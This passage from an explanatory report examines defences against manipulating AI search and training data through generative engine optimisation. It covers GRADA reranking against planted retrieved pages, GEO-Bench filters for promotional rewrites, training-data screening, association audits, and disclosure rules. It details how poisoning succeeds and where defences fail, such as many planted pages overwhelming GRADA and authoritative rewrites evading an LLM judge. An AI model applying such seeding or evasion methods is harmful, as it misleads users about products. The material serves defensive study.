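Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, tested a defence that also compares retrieved pages with each other, but treats similarity as a good sign. They reasoned that a planted page closely matches the question, because it has to get retrieved, but has less in common with the genuine pages. Their system retrieves ten pages instead of the usual five and gives each pair of pages, a and b, a weight:

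w(a, b) = max{ s(a, b) − α [s(a, q) + s(b, q)], 0 }

Here s measures how similar two texts are, q is the question, and α, which the researchers set to 0.4, controls the penalty for resembling the question. As an invented example, suppose two genuine pages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 each to the question. The weight of their connection is 0.8 − 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4. A planted page has a similarity of 0.9 to the question but 0.35 to one of the genuine pages. The formula gives 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.5) = −0.21, which becomes 0, so the planted page has no connection to that genuine page.

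Each page then repeatedly passes part of its score to connected pages, much as pages did through links in Google's original PageRank algorithm. Well-connected pages rise in the ranking, and the model receives the top five.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues planted a page with a false answer to each question. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 gave the planted answer 55.7% of the time. With GRADA, it did so 3.0% of the time, and its rate of correct answers rose from 33.3% to 58.0%. Two ordinary reranking programs, which sort pages by relevance to the question, only reduced the planted answers to 51.5% and 46.5%. On questions that require combining facts from different pages, GRADA lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 50.0% when no page was planted.

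These results may not carry over to a GEO campaign. Zheng and colleagues planted only one page per question, because when five were planted, they took all five places and the attack always succeeded. They acknowledge that GRADA relies on planted pages being a minority and gets weaker as their number grows. If seven of the ten retrieved pages came from Tarnwick's campaign, they would support each other, and the page with the impact-test results might be the outlier. A system could avoid this by merging the campaign's pages first, as *GEOHunter* recommends, but neither study tested the two methods together.

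A paid listicle may also resemble honest ones much more than a false answer resembles true ones, because it covers the same helmets in the same terms. The penalty for matching the question could lower a paid page titled "The safest helmet for commuting", but it would also lower an honest page with that title.

### Filters for promotional wording

A simpler approach is to look for text that reads like promotion. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, tested this on 729 items, mostly products, in lists of up to ten. They changed one item's description at a time by 15 methods, asked language models to rank each list, and checked whether three kinds of filter could detect the changes:

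- a list of promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice";
- a measure of perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict;
- a second language model acting as a judge of whether the description contains anything meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

The perplexity filter detected the methods that add strings of garbled text, but it was ineffective against ordinary rewrites, which were more predictable than the original descriptions. The table shows how the other two filters performed against some of these rewrites. The gains are for the main ranking model, converted to places in a ten-item list.

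| Change to the description | Average gain | Flagged by word list | Flagged by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 places | 6% | 6% |
| Several styles of improvement combined | 1.1 places | 74% | 31% |
| Added quotations | 0.9 places | 40% | 76% |
| Added statistics | 0.8 places | 19% | 74% |
| More authoritative tone | 0.7 places | 31% | 10% |

The authoritative rewrites are the closest to opinion, since a writer can change the tone without adding a fact. The judge missed 90% of them, and filtering by the judge barely reduced their average gain. Flagging any description that failed either filter was more effective, leaving every rewrite with a gain of less than half a place, but it also flagged 10% of the unchanged descriptions.

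Honest sellers could fare far worse than that. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of untouched descriptions in four collections, the judge flagged 43% of the untouched descriptions in a fifth. Martinez warns that a strict filter may penalise small publishers that legitimately describe their own products, while a lenient one favours whoever can publish the most. Tarnwick, for example, has to explain on its own website why anyone should buy its helmets, whereas Osterby can leave much of that to decades of reviews by other people.

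These filters would be unlikely to flag a sentence that only mentions a name. For example, "Our guide to helmet safety covers Osterby, Tarnwick and four other makers" is predictable, contains no sales language, and tells a buyer what the guide covers.

### Screening training data

For training data, Graf and colleagues propose three measures against planted comments:

- Remove readers' comments from web pages before training, or filter them separately from the main text.
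- Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or flag them for review.
- Compare saved copies of the same page from different dates, and treat it as riskier if new comments have appeared.

They tested none of these measures, though they included an existing filter for duplicate documents, which did not change how many planted comments survived. That is unsurprising if the filter compares whole documents, because the same comment can appear below very different articles.

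All three measures would largely miss placements, because a paid article is the main text of its page, the website's own staff may have posted it, and a new page has no earlier copy to compare it with. Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms could also hurt independent writers, and a developer might lose a lot of honest writing about helmets while keeping the paid listicles. Many small sites run on WordPress, which can allow anonymous comments. In Graf and colleagues' sample, 85.2% of the pages with comments used it.

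Merging coordinated pages would be a more direct defence, because it would undo the change in co-occurrence. In the earlier example, 90 paid pages raised the share of Tarnwick documents that contain "reliable" from 1% to about 9.2%. If the developer counted those 90 pages as one, the share would be 11 out of 1,001, or about 1.1%. But the developer would first have to recognise that the pages belong together. A web archive may not record which account posted each article or what else that account has published. Blocking known sources is easier but misses copies on other sites, as the study of Chinese state media showed.

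### Auditing a model's associations

An auditor can also test the model itself, without knowing what anyone published. Graf and colleagues' name-swapping measure suits this well. The auditor writes a few hundred sentences such as "Tarnwick makes safer helmets than Osterby" and records how often the model assigns a higher probability to the original than to the version with the names swapped. If the developer doesn't reveal probabilities, she can ask for recommendations many times instead, naming Tarnwick first in half of the prompts and Osterby first in the other half. She turns off web search to exclude the effects of retrieval, and repeats the test on each new version of the model.

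She has to compare each version of the model with the one before it, and Tarnwick with similar companies, because an untouched model may not score 50%. Graf and colleagues' models preferred the chosen brands 51.3% to 56.5% of the time before anyone had planted anything. Suppose Tarnwick's score against Osterby rises from 40% to 52% between two versions, while five other new helmet makers gain an average of 9 points. Then only 3 of Tarnwick's 12 points are specific to Tarnwick.

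Even those 3 points wouldn't reveal manipulation. Tarnwick may have won a test and earned good reviews, or the developer may have collected pages from different websites. The shift could also come from later training, as in Parikh's study.

Martinez describes a similar problem with web traffic. A website's owner changed some of its pages to attract AI search, and visits from ChatGPT rose by a factor of 5.7. But visits to the pages the owner had not changed also rose, by a factor of 3.5, because ChatGPT was growing. An analysis that allowed for this growth estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82, and a placebo test left it uncertain whether this effect was real.

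To show that a campaign caused a shift, the auditor would also need evidence about the publishing, such as a contract or a network of accounts that promoted Tarnwick before the developer collected its data. Retraining the model without those pages would give better evidence, but only the developer of a commercial model can do that. Wen and colleagues argue for outside audits of commercial influence on AI answers. An audit of associations could at least show investigators which brands and topics to examine.

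### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Finding a coordinated campaign doesn't settle whether anyone should stop it. Honest companies also want people to associate their names with safety, and they hire agencies to help. Martinez points out that helpful rewriting and outright attacks both work by changing the text a model reads, so the difference must lie in the limits that the writer respects. He proposes four tests:

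- **Preserved meaning:** the facts and qualifications in the text remain true.
- **Authentic evidence:** readers can verify its statistics, reviews and references.
- **No hidden instructions:** the page informs the user and doesn't give the model secret commands.
- **Disclosure and fairness:** the text reveals its commercial purpose and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

The sentence "For city riding we put Tarnwick first and Osterby second" fails the test of disclosure if Tarnwick paid for it and the page doesn't say so, even though it distorts no facts, cites no evidence and gives the model no commands. An undisclosed paid mention of the name alone fails the same test. A comment by a contractor who falsely claims to have worn the helmet also fails the test of evidence, because it offers an invented experience as support.

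Selected truths are harder to judge, because a test designed for rewriting doesn't fully cover text that was misleading from the start. Suppose an editor shortens "No Tarnwick helmet has been recalled in the eight months since sales began" to "No Tarnwick helmet has been recalled". She has removed a qualification, so the new version arguably fails to preserve the meaning. If she had written the short sentence from scratch, readers would see the same words, but there would have been no earlier meaning to preserve.

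In most cases, then, associative seeding fails only the disclosure test, and a company that praises its helmets on its own website passes every test. *GEOHunter* notes that whether unlabelled placements count as manipulation depends on the standard. It follows the Chinese rule that advertising must be identifiable, so it treats an unlabelled paid article as covert advertising even if the article is accurate.

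That standard seems right for human readers, who can discount an article once they know who paid for it. It works less well for people who rely on an assistant, which may leave the label out. Wen and colleagues therefore want disclosure in the answer itself. An AI search system could pass on the label from a page it retrieved. It is hard to see how a developer could disclose the source of an association learned in training, because it may come from thousands of pages, only some of them paid for.

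Martinez's tests also apply to one text at a time. If 100 websites each publish an accurate, labelled ranking with Tarnwick first, every page may pass the tests. But an assistant that counts them as 100 separate opinions will greatly overestimate how many people independently prefer Tarnwick. That overestimate is a reason to merge coordinated pages even when the publisher has followed every rule.

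### Rules on undisclosed promotion

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of any connection between an advertiser and an endorser that people wouldn't expect and that would affect how they judge the endorsement. A separate rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and company-controlled review sites presented as independent. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats undisclosed paid editorial content as always unfair. Tarnwick would therefore risk breaking the law in both places by buying an unlabelled listicle, even if every sentence about helmets were true.

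These rules focus on what consumers can see, so what they require is less clear when an assistant turns a properly labelled article into an unlabelled recommendation. They also concern commerce, while a foreign government's political messages, like those of Clock Tower X, come under FARA in the United States.

China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable, and *GEOHunter* reports that an enforcement guide from August 2024 applies this rule to unlabelled online content that promotes goods or services. On 30 April 2026, about six weeks after CCTV's broadcast on the invented wristband, the Cyberspace Administration of China launched a campaign against misuse of AI. In a bulletin on 2 September, it classed malicious marketing through GEO as data poisoning. The bicycle brand's campaign largely stopped publishing rankings in the same few days, but the researchers could not establish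 a link. They suggest that regulators should pursue agencies and their pools of accounts instead of single articles, because one campaign can use so many accounts.

Google's spam rules depend more on a publisher's purpose than on whether anyone paid. An earlier version defined spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate Search in order to rank highly. The current policy adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and explains that it extended existing rules to AI answers without creating new ones.

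Several of those rules could apply to a seeding campaign. Google prohibits generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether or not the pages are accurate. It also acts against third-party content that a website publishes mainly to exploit the site's established ranking. In the European Economic Area, it may rank this content separately from the rest of the site, but doesn't penalise it. Google allows advertorials meant for the site's own readers.

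The rules on paid links are less relevant, because an article can name Tarnwick without linking to its website. If a paid article does link there, the rules require the link to carry a tag that tells Google not to count it towards rankings.

PPC Land quotes Google as warning that seeking "inauthentic mentions" of a product "isn't as helpful as it might seem", which is closer to advice than to a ban. Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, publicly asked whether the warning covers paid mentions. According to PPC Land, it is still unclear how Google will tell manufactured mentions from genuine ones. Google's systems for detecting unnatural links took years to develop.

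Google can move offending sites down its search results or leave them out, but this doesn't directly affect what other companies do with the same pages. A listicle that Google removes from its results can still be in another developer's training data, and another assistant can still retrieve it.
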